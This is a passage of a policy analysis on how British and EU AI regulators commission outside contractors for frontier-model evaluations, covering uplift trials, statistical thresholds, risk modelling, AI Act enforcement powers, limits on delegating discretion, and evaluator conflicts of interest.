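AISI paid Imperial College Projects £210,281 to test whether a model's answers would help people do something in practice, which written questions cannot show. The test was to be a randomised trial, which assigns people different kinds of help by chance. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes people with varying levels of biology expertise carrying out a laboratory task with an internet search engine, a leading AI model or a human expert. The comparison with a human expert is useful to officials because a model could be better than a search engine and still much worse than a good teacher.

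Trials like this need many people. In August 2025 DSIT signed a £5 million contract with Prolific, a company that recruits research participants (DSIT, 2025). It covers about 20 uplift studies averaging 200 people, each lasting around four hours, and 20 to 40 larger studies of AI's effects on people. The contract is worth more than half the planned value of the entire EU tender, and it pays only for participants and the platform to reach them. Each of the Commission's risk lots has a far smaller budget for all its work, so its contractors can probably afford few studies of this size.

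Even 200 people may be too few to detect a real effect. With 100 in each of two groups and about half of them succeeding, the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates is roughly 14 percentage points, so a model that raised the success rate by ten points could easily appear to have no effect. The task is also a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, and the AI Security Institute notes that testers need evidence from domain experts that such a substitute is appropriate.

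Red-teaming has a similar problem, since a failed attempt may reflect the red-teamer's skill or the time available as much as the model's limits.

The briefings are meant to keep this work up to date. AISI has bought something similar for critical infrastructure. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, a procurement website listing, describes a £348,959 contract with RAND Europe to develop ways to identify and monitor AI risks for departments and regulators. The work ran from January to July 2026, according to Contracts Finder (2026). A briefing fails if officials read about a new incident and nobody changes the risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumption behind each number, and the evidence for it, so that maintainers can see which estimates a new incident affects.

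### A worked example

In the grid scenario, suppose the contractor writes 200 questions about diagnosing faults in control software. Experts answer 60% of them correctly, and the workshop sets the threshold at 60%. A new AI model then answers 114 correctly, or 57%, so it seems to be below the threshold.

But the 200 questions are a sample of those the contractor could have written, and a different 200 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences tend to be. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here *p* is 0.57 and *n* is 200, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 50% to 64%, and includes the threshold.

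The model has therefore crossed the threshold if the rule uses the upper end of the interval, but not if it uses the score itself, known as the point estimate.

Suppose another team gives the same model better prompts and a tool for searching technical manuals. The model's score rises eight points to 65%, or 130 correct answers, with an interval from about 58% to 72%.

| Rule for crossing the 60% threshold | Score of 57% | Score of 65% |
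|---|---|---|
| Point estimate reaches 60% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Upper end of the interval reaches 60% | Crossed | Crossed |
| Lower end of the interval reaches 60% | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Smaller problems could also change the finding. If the automated grader wrongly rejected six good answers, the original score should have been exactly 60%. The expert baseline has a margin of error too. If it came from 200 expert answers, and the two scores vary independently, the model could be anywhere from 13 points worse than the experts to 7 points better.

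To bring the upper end of the interval below 60% for a model that scores 57%, the contractor would need a much longer test, with about 1,050 questions. AISI usually collects five answers to each question and averages the grades, which reduces the variation from the model's own answers but not from the choice of questions.

### Four judgements behind the finding

The arithmetic in the example is simple and correct. The finding depended on four judgements: which scenarios to count, where to put the threshold, how hard to work on elicitation and how to treat uncertainty.

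The contractor tested fault diagnosis because the workshop had chosen an inexperienced attacker. If the workshop had chosen a skilled team that wanted to work faster, the contractor might have measured the time saved, and a score of 57% would have been of little use to officials. The choice of subject also matters, because the AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security. A low score in one area therefore does not rule out serious help in another.

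The threshold equals the expert score, but there is no obvious reason for danger to begin there. A novice might make much more progress with a model that is right half the time than with no help. But a novice who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones might make no progress even with a model that is right 60% of the time. An uplift study could help officials choose between these views if it resembled the real task closely enough.

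Evaluators also have to decide whose abilities elicitation should represent. The inexperienced attacker in the scenario would probably not build special tools, which favors using the 57%. But tools that only experts have today may be in ordinary chat products next year. AISI usually makes one broad effort with the best techniques it can find, to estimate what highly skilled users could achieve. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise, because ideally the institute would repeat the work for each type of user.

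If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions that they use for the final score, the score will be too high, so AISI keeps a separate set of questions for each purpose. Under time pressure, testers are probably more likely to underestimate a model. Ziosi and colleagues list tests that gave models less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users might have.

How officials treat uncertainty depends on which mistake would be worse. If they use the upper end of the interval, a model has to score 53% or less on the 200 questions to stay below the 60% threshold. If they use the lower end, it can score up to about 66%. The same threshold can therefore be strict or lenient, depending on a rule that may appear only in an annex. A short test is more likely to flag a safe model under an upper-end rule, so a company would want more questions, whereas under a lower-end rule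 a short test makes a dangerous model harder to flag.

AI Office staff take part in the workshops, so they can see how the contractor arrived at the scenarios and the threshold. They could more easily overlook the choices about elicitation and how to handle uncertainty, because both look like technical settings. Officials need to see these choices before the test, whoever has the authority to make them.

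### How well anyone can check a risk model

In most fields, modellers check a risk model against what happened. Insurers can compare flood predictions with flood records. AI risk modellers cannot do this for catastrophes, because none has occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can show such a model to be valid, although waiting for the evidence would defeat its purpose. SaferAI, whose staff helped to write the paper, is responsible for risk modelling on Lot 1, so the Commission's contractor is well aware of the problem.

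Modellers can still make partial checks. They can change one number at a time to see how much the result moves. An error in the success rate for one step matters less if a large change to that rate hardly affects the total, but officials should put little weight on a conclusion that a small change would reverse. Modellers can also test individual parts of the risk model. Before running an uplift study, for instance, they could predict how much an AI model would help novices at one step, then compare the prediction with the result. This seems the most useful check the paper proposes, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. However, it covers only one step and cannot show how often people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

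Modellers can also build several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but show that the same protective measure would reduce it most, and officials could then choose that measure with more confidence. Such a shared result is weaker evidence if all the models use the same experts or the same test scores. The problem is worse when modellers replace human experts with AI systems, which some have tried because experts are scarce and expensive. An AI system would then help estimate the danger of systems much like itself, and might have the same blind spots.

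A more detailed risk model is not necessarily better. A model with dozens of steps looks more precise than one with five, but each extra step needs another estimate, and participants in the workshop doubted that the available data could justify much complexity. Uplift data may also become harder to interpret as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because records of what attackers achieve without it will become scarce.

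The connection between a test score and the risk model may be the weakest. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine the two and list this among the field's open problems. In the grid example, somebody would have to decide how much a score of 57% on written questions raises the attacker's chance of success. At present that is mostly an expert's estimate, even if the contractor wrote the test carefully.

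Britain has paid for outside help with both methods and measurement. In October 2025, DSIT awarded SaferAI a £63,543 contract to review AISI's approach to risk assessment, in a direct award with no other bidders (DSIT, 2025). Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but the reviewers have no more outcome data than AISI did. The National Physical Laboratory received a contract worth £10.5 million before tax for a Centre for AI Measurement, whose tasks include research on good practice in evaluating highly capable systems (Find a Tender, 2026). This work could make test scores more reliable, which would help officials whichever risk model they use.

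For now, risk models are better suited to setting priorities than to fixing thresholds. An estimate that is too low overall can still help officials see which step of an attack would be easiest to block. But if the workshop has missed some scenarios, the risk at any given level of capability is higher than estimated, and a threshold based on that estimate will probably be too lenient. Officials can add a safety margin, but they have no record of past outcomes to help them decide how large it should be.

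## Who decides: technical assistance and official judgement

A contractor's threshold has no legal force of its own. It matters to an AI company once the European Commission relies on it to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or impose a fine. Articles 89 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act give the Commission these powers. Some of these articles name the AI Office instead, but the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

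### From monitoring to a fine

Outsiders can contribute at every step, but only the Commission can bind a company.

| Step | What outsiders may do | What only the Commission may do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | Supply evidence; companies that build on a model may file a formal complaint | Decide what to pursue |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel may warn of a risk | Decide whether to act on the warning |
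| Information request (Article 91) | Suggest questions; the scientific panel may ask for a request | Send the request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Build tests; carry out the evaluation, if appointed as independent experts | Open the evaluation, appoint the experts and demand access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | Advise on what would reduce the risk | Require a company to change, restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
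| Fine (Article 101) | Supply evidence | Find an infringement and set the fine |

Monitoring is the step most open to outside input. It can draw on contractors' briefings and on complaints from downstream providers, which are companies that build someone else's model into their own products. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, but its whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI company. A well-supported complaint can give the Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq's analysis, though it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

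The scientific panel can warn the AI Office more formally, by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers, but it doesn't have to. The panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times. Its founding rules, in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, require a majority of members, or 31 of the 60, to support an alert. A member who wants the Commission to demand information from a company needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. Even then, the Office can refuse if the request looks unnecessary or disproportionate, or puts confidential data at risk.

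Contractors have no such procedure. If FAR.AI's team found a worrying biological capability, it would tell the AI Office, but it could not force a vote or a formal answer if officials disagreed. It might persuade panel members to take up the matter, unless its contract required it to keep the finding confidential.

The panel also works more publicly than the contractors do. Its secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, and any opinions that do not reveal confidential material. The Commission appoints the panel's members and chair and pays for the tasks that the AI Office requests, but members can begin work on an alert without asking the Office first.

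Article 91 requires the Commission, when requesting information from a company, to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Contractors could be very useful here because an official might ask only for a company's test scores, while an experienced evaluator would also ask how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

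Before evaluating a model itself, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model either when the company's answers are not enough to assess its compliance with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. Once a model is on the market, a contractor could presumably also test it as an ordinary customer and pass the results to the Office for its monitoring.

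Such informal results could prompt an official evaluation, but they could not always replace one. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not set that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though those measures are usually harsher. The Commission would still have to show that such measures were necessary and appropriate. If a company offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and close the matter. A contractor can advise on whether the commitments would work, but cannot accept them on the Commission's behalf.

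Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Officials would have little time to check a contractor's work in such a case, so they would depend on it most when the stakes for the company were highest.

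A fine takes longer to impose because Article 101 requires the Commission to send the company preliminary findings first. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Commission must also find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A contractor may have produced the central evidence, but its expertise in testing does not qualify it to decide whether a company was negligent.

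### Three routes to appointment

The Commission adopted the 2026 regulation two weeks before its enforcement powers began. Article 4 of the regulation provides three ways to appoint independent experts under Article 92.

The Commission can publish an open call with selection criteria. It can also use the call to set up a standing list of experts, and then choose from the list without another selection procedure. This would help when a company releases a model at short notice and the Office needs a particular specialist.

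It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must first check whether the evaluation would compromise any task a member is already doing for the panel and, if so, reassign that task. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor on the panel probably could not pass an evaluation to her research group. Members are therefore better suited to designing a small test or interpreting its results than to running hundreds of trials.

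For larger jobs, the Commission can appoint experts through public procurement under Article 167 of the Financial Regulation, which governs EU spending. This route would best suit an organisation with engineers, computing power and secure facilities.

The Commission has to assess whether each expert is independent of AI companies. The company whose model is under evaluation can submit reasoned objections to the choice.

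### Whether the tender's contractors are independent experts

The contractors won their lots as technical assistants, and they keep that role unless the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model. The tender was titled "technical assistance", and bidding closed almost 11 months before the Commission adopted the rules on appointment. When FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis announced their wins, they did not claim the status of independent experts.

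Still, the Commission could probably appoint some of them. The tender was a public procurement, and Article 4 does not require a separate competition for each evaluation. The work also overlaps with an independent expert's. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists on-demand technical assessments among Capgemini's tasks, along with methods for checking compliance with the Act.

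Winning a lot in the 2025 tender cannot by itself make a contractor an appointed expert. The Commission has to judge an expert's independence from the provider concerned, and in 2025 it could not have done this for models that did not yet exist. The expert must also declare any interests. The published rules do not specify whether the 2025 tender can serve as the procurement procedure for a later appointment, or how much a contractor can do in an official evaluation before it needs an appointment.

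Suppose a contractor writes the 200 questions in the electricity grid example and proposes the 60% threshold, and AI Office staff then run the test. The contractor would not need an appointment, because officials would be carrying out the evaluation. The company would have no right under the 2026 regulation to object to the contractor in advance, even though the contractor shaped most of the finding. If the Commission instead hired an outside engineer to run the same questions on its behalf, the engineer would need an appointment, and the company could object.

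The company could challenge the test later. If the Commission relied on the contractor's report in its preliminary findings, it would have to give the company a copy, with any business secrets removed. Lawyers and technical experts from outside the company could see more of the file under strict terms. But companies have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and it is unclear whether these include a contractor's workshop notes. The notes could be very important in a dispute because they may record the scenarios and thresholds that the workshop rejected.

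Evaluators that companies hire to meet their own duties under Article 55 of the Act are a separate group. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system the AI Office is developing to score them, but a high score would not make an evaluator an Article 92 expert.

### Legal limits on handing over discretion

EU law has restricted this kind of delegation since 1958, when the Court of Justice decided *Meroni v High Authority*. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not wide discretion that would amount to making economic policy.

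The Court has since applied the doctrine less strictly to public agencies. In 2014 it upheld an EU financial regulator's power to ban short selling in emergencies, because legislation closely defined when and how the regulator could act. AI contractors have a weaker case for holding such powers, because they are private organisations and the AI Act gives them no decisions to make.

The Financial Regulation applies a similar limit to contracts. Under Article 62 of the current version, from 2024, the Commission may not use a contract to outsource tasks that involve exercising public authority and discretionary judgement. It may therefore hire a contractor to build a test or estimate a probability, but not to decide that a company must withdraw its model.

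Thresholds are harder to classify as technical assistance or official judgement, because the European Commission's tender has contractors and officials produce them together. This is lawful if officials can change the threshold a contractor proposes. If they adopt every proposal because they cannot judge it, the contractor is in practice making a decision that is formally the Commission's.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Technische Universität München* (1991). A university had asked to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty, and the Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The Court found that the Commission had always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information, and that the experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge. The Court declared the decision invalid. An AI company could cite this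 case to argue that the Commission had accepted a test when no one involved knew enough about the subject.

Officials may also reject expert advice. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although a scientific committee had not found that the drug posed an immediate risk. The court held that public institutions, not scientists, decide how much risk society should accept. But an institution that departs from expert advice must give reasons that meet a comparable scientific standard. The AI Office therefore needs enough expertise to accept or reject a contractor's conclusion.

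The US Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. These functions include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements in government decisions. Contractors may still gather information and give advice or recommendations.

In a 2011 policy letter, the White House's procurement office warned agencies against contractor work so extensive, or so close to a final product, that it effectively pre-empts officials' decisions. The warning would matter for the classified threshold that the director of the National Security Agency applies to AI models. A contractor could design the hacking tests and recommend a cut-off, but it would come much closer to performing the government's function if it supplied a finished list of "covered"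 models that the director had no practical means of checking.

### Why Britain's position is different

The AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything, so it has no regulatory decision to delegate. If an official adopts a contractor's mistaken conclusion, ministers receive bad advice, but the company's legal position stays the same. The institute can therefore use contractors more freely than the AI Office can.

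Companies and the public also have fewer formal protections in Britain. British companies have no equivalent of the AI Act's procedure, which gives a company preliminary findings, a fixed period to respond and access to the evidence. Ministers answer to Parliament for what they do with the institute's advice, and the most senior civil servant in a department answers for its spending, but neither is likely to expose a badly chosen prompt or threshold.

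Britain makes public authorities responsible for assessing AI risk, even without regulatory power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found ten British provisions that do this, more than in any other jurisdiction it covered. In the EU, Korea, Kenya and Japan, the duty falls mainly on companies.

The clause that the government tabled in October would bring Britain closer to the EU's position by allowing inspections of AI companies. The Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994 lets ministers authorise contractors to perform some statutory functions, but generally not to enter, search or seize property. Unless the new law allowed them to do more, contractors could advise inspectors on what to look for but generally could not carry out searches themselves.

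### Assessing risk and managing it

The idea that experts should estimate a risk and officials should decide what to do about it owes much to a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report divided risk assessment into four parts: whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how many people are exposed and how much they are exposed to, and what the overall risk is. Risk management came afterwards, when officials weighed the risk against costs, law and public values.

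The council wanted a clear distinction between the two activities but advised against giving them to separate organisations. It accepted that assessors had to make choices that science could not settle, such as how to apply results from animal studies to humans. It recommended written guidelines so that assessors would make these choices consistently and openly.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, raised a more fundamental objection in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that scientific advisers to US regulators routinely made judgements about policy as well as fact. In her account, scientists and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy, and calling a question "scientific" can give experts authority over it. Strictly separating science from policy would therefore hide value choices without removing them.

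Setting a threshold shows how each view is partly right. Suppose a test suggests that a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and officials can restrict it or leave it alone. Leaving a dangerous model alone does harm *M*, and restricting a safe one does harm *F*. Officials minimise the expected harm by restricting the model when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

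If restricting a safe model would cost €50 million and missing a dangerous one would cost €450 million, officials should act once *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 10%. If the two mistakes would cost the same, the threshold rises to 50%. Under the council's approach, the contractor would estimate *p* and officials would decide how bad each mistake is. A contractor that delivers a single threshold has made both judgements, even if nobody in the workshop discussed the costs.

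Jasanoff's objection applies to *p* as well. The contractor has to define "dangerous" before it can estimate the probability. It might count a six-hour blackout but not a one-hour blackout, or financial losses but not public fear. These choices can change *p* considerably, and they look technical to anyone who sees only the final percentage.

The AI Act leaves plenty of room for such choices. Its article on required measures gives no number for "serious and substantiated concern", so a threshold can determine in practice what counts as serious. Companies also set their own thresholds. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies choose the level of risk they will accept under the EU's Code of Practice, but they must define it in advance so that they cannot relax it just before a release. A model could therefore stay within its developer's threshold and still exceed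 the one that the AI Office developed with its contractor. The Office would then have to explain why its own threshold should prevail.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies make similar choices when they decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. It proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The same approach would work for contractors, who could list the alternatives they considered for each threshold and how each would change the result.

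Contractors may also have views on how the Office should regulate. GovAI, a subcontractor on the chemical and biological lot, has published nine recommendations for assessing biological risks in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The paper argues that companies currently have considerable discretion over how they evaluate these risks, which makes results hard to compare. Having published these recommendations, GovAI's staff are difficult to see as neutral technicians when they help to model threats for the Office, though the recommendations may well be right and publishing them lets others disagree.

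The distinction between assessment and management is even weaker when the outside work is legal. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, under which companies assign responsibility for systemic risk among their own staff. The commitment covers four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that management works.

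The study interprets the commitment through its wording, related law and purpose, taking account of proportionality. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, recommends priorities for companies and provides a detailed checklist. The comparison resembles assessment, because a reader can check it against the facts. The priorities are closer to management, because they concern what companies ought to do first, which no test result could settle.

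The study's official publication record lists the Commission's digital directorate, DG CNECT, as the only author and names no individual or contractor. If outside lawyers wrote the study, companies reading the checklist cannot tell whose judgement it reflects. The study does not bind companies or judges, but officials could come to treat the checklist as the normal way to comply. Naming the authors and stating whether the AI Office endorses the conclusions would make clear who is responsible for them.

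### Who answers for a mistake

According to Recital 169 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. It can also cancel, reduce or increase fines. EU courts usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they still check the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court held that evidence must be accurate, reliable, consistent and able to support the conclusion.

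The Commission has to defend its decision even if a contractor made the underlying mistake. It might be able to recover money from the contractor for careless work, depending on the contract. It would have a much weaker claim over an honest estimate that later proved wrong. A company that suffered losses because of the decision could also seek damages from the EU, but it would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

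These remedies work mainly against findings that are too strict, because a company has reason to challenge a threshold that wrongly flags its model but not one that wrongly clears it. Members of the public would find it hard to bring a case over an order the Commission never made. Contractors and officials may therefore learn to fear false alarms more than missed dangers, unless the Commission also records and reviews its decisions not to act.

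The law makes the Commission responsible for the outcome but does not divide the work behind it. The table gives a workable division for the four judgements, in which contractors make proposals and officials decide on them before seeing the result.

| Judgement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who must give reasons | Who answers for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios to count | The contractor, with the AI Office, in workshops | The AI Office | The contractor for its proposals; the Office for any scenario it leaves out | The Commission |
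| Where to put the threshold | The contractor, as several options with the expected harm at each | Senior Commission officials | The Commission, including how it weighed the two kinds of mistake | The Commission, in court and politically |
| How hard to work on elicitation | The contractor or independent expert who will run the test | The AI Office, in the test plan | The tester, for the methods used and any departure from the plan | The tester to the Commission; the Commission to everyone else |
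| How to treat uncertainty | The contractor, with the error rates under each rule | The AI Office, under a policy that senior officials approve | The AI Office, in the finding itself | The Commission |

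## Conflicts of interest among evaluation contractors

Officials who receive a contractor's proposal also need to know whether the contractor has a stake in the result, because a tester with a reason to hold back may produce a low score. Even an honest tester who hopes for more work from the company may stop after the fifth set of prompts instead of the tenth.

### How a conflict arises

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when an evaluator earns money from the company it is testing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on a single AI company. It compares this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset the client. When a government pays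 for a test, the contractor no longer receives a fee from the company for that test, but it may still earn more from the company under another contract.

Future income can have the same effect. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company under test. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this question does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He cites METR's disclosures about an assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the talks, but a less candid evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

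Former employees may also hold shares in the company, which they often cannot sell for some time after leaving. If an evaluator has €400,000 in shares and a bad finding cuts the share price by 5%, she loses €20,000. A consultancy that sells a provider's products also loses business if the Commission withdraws the provider's model. It may gain if the Commission restricts a competitor's model, so a tie to one company can also bias a test of another.

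Evaluators can depend on companies without taking their money, as METR's disclosure about free computing shows. NPR reported that METR also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR has since adopted a policy of weighing the skills it needs against potential bias. Donors may also influence evaluators, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets these donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

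Government money creates conflicts too. A contractor that wants its contract renewed may lean towards the finding officials seem to want. That could be a clear breach if the AI Office is building a case, or a reassuring result if ministers are trying to attract investment. A contractor that sells risk assessments also benefits when officials stay worried.

### Ties on the public record

Capgemini, which leads the Commission's work on cyber offence, has a long-standing partnership with Google Cloud and helps businesses adopt Google's AI products. Google also develops the Gemini models, which fall under the AI Act, so Capgemini has a commercial interest in a company whose models its tests may cover. A partnership is not evidence of a biased test, and large IT consultancies commonly have such partnerships, often with several competing companies.

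SecureBio's testing for OpenAI gives it early experience with new models, which makes SecureBio more useful to the Commission. But a biology test that SecureBio writes for the Commission may one day evaluate a model from its own client.

The consulting firm Accenture has a closer tie of this kind, although in a private arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide embedded assessors. The firm was already working with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. According to NPR, the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

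Later that month, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from an industry group. Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on its findings, and AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. The signatories have no power to enforce these conditions.

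In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office hired Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, to support the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were about to complain to the European Ombudsman that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups had already criticised the drafting process in April. Both articles appeared while the groups were preparing to file, so they report only an allegation.

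Wavestone is now part of Capgemini's team on cyber offence. In its *Business Ethics Charter* (2026), the firm commits to fighting conflicts of interest and expects its staff and business partners to act ethically. To judge a particular evaluation, though, the Commission would also need to know which AI companies Wavestone works with and on what terms.

### The BlackRock contract

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined a similar problem outside AI. In July 2019, the European Commission invited bids for a study on building environmental, social and governance factors into EU banking rules. In March 2020, it chose BlackRock Investment Management from nine bidders. The company was part of the world's largest asset manager and was the only large investment manager to bid. According to the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's decision to award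 a contract to BlackRock Investment Management*, the bid raised concerns because the company had a financial interest in the field.

Marsh and Gillespie (2020) reported in *EU watchdog warns of risks after BlackRock appointed as ESG advisor* that the Ombudsman had concluded the Commission had not done enough to exclude legitimate doubt about conflicts of interest. Yet the Ombudsman's formal decision recorded no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2020). Weak rules help explain why. The Ombudsman found that internal guidance fell seriously short in telling officials how to assess conflicts, and that the Financial Regulation's definition of a conflict was too vague to help. Officials could therefore follow the rules and still choose a bidder with a serious conflict.

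The ruling could not cancel the contract. In April 2021, the Commission replied that it was considering changes to the Financial Regulation, including requiring bidders to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Agence Europe's *'BlackRock' case, Commission responds to European Ombudsman's recommendations*.

The Ombudsman treated BlackRock's conflict of interest as a problem even though BlackRock was only going to write the banking study and officials would have decided what to do with it. The same concern applies to contractors on the AI tender. The Commission had eight other bids for the banking study, so it could not blame its choice on a lack of suppliers.

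### What Article 3 requires

The Commission now has more specific rules for the independent experts it appoints to evaluate AI models. They are in Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 3 doesn't cover a contractor that only writes tests or advises on thresholds.

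To judge whether an expert is independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, the European Commission must take three things into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

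None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission can conclude that an old contract was too small to matter, or look back further than 12 months if an earlier one was large. The regulation does not define "resources", which could include free computing. It also does not specify whether earlier appointments count for or against an expert. Several appointments might show that the expert is reliable or has come to depend on the Commission's money.

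Article 3 adopts the rules for the scientific panel, which require each expert to declare anything that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Experts must also remain independent throughout their appointment.

The Commission may end an appointment if a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. It may also do so if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The regulation attributes these observations to paragraph 4, apparently meaning paragraph 5.)

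The high standard of proof for providers makes it harder for them to delay an evaluation by attacking the evaluator. It could also make an old conflict harder to act on than a new one. Serious doubt is enough to act on if an expert signs a consulting contract with a provider during the evaluation. But if the expert signed the contract before being appointed and hid it, the expert's circumstances haven't changed since the appointment, so the Commission might have to rely on the provider to prove the conflict beyond question.

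### The Future of Life Institute's critique

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) described its check for shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and its review of contracts from the previous 12 months. Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), submitted in April on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, argued that these criteria were weaker than those of other EU bodies that protect public health.

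According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consulting and strategic advice, even without a contract or payment. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years, including investments, research funding and intellectual property. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

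Uuk also criticised the draft for overlooking research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards. The Commission adopted some of his proposals, at least in part.

| Uuk's proposal | Final Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Require a declaration of interests | Included |
| Cover close family in the declaration | Included |
| Cover the previous three years in the declaration | No fixed period |
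| Publish the declaration | Not required for experts from outside the scientific panel |
| Bar experts with current ties to any provider, including funding and computing | In part: experts must stay independent, but the text does not list these ties |
| Let recent industry staff serve without restrictions on past ties until 2 August 2028 | Not included |
| After that date, exclude anyone with a conflicting tie in the previous 12 months | Not included |
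| Bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months after the appointment | Not included |
| Require the Commission to remove an expert who loses independence | In part: the Commission may do so |
| Require experts to report new conflicts and withdraw | Not stated |

The final text also requires the Commission to consider contracts with providers other than the one under evaluation. Neither Uuk nor PPC Land lists earlier work for the Commission among the draft's criteria, so that criterion may also be new. The Commission could have made these changes for its own reasons or because someone asked for them.

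The most significant omission is probably the 12-month restriction on later jobs. An evaluator could approve a model in March and join its developer in April without breaking Article 3, as long as the two did not agree on the job during the evaluation. The same regulation requires a company's outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's confidential file to tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. That rule protects secrets and does not forbid the job, but the Commission could easily have required its own evaluators to report later jobs too.

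Publishing contractors' declarations of interest would have been a simpler improvement. The public can read the declared interests of a scientific panel member who evaluates a model, but may not be able to read those of a consultancy doing the same work. Journalists and competitors often know about ties that officials miss, and they can report an omission only if they can see the declaration.

### Four invented cases

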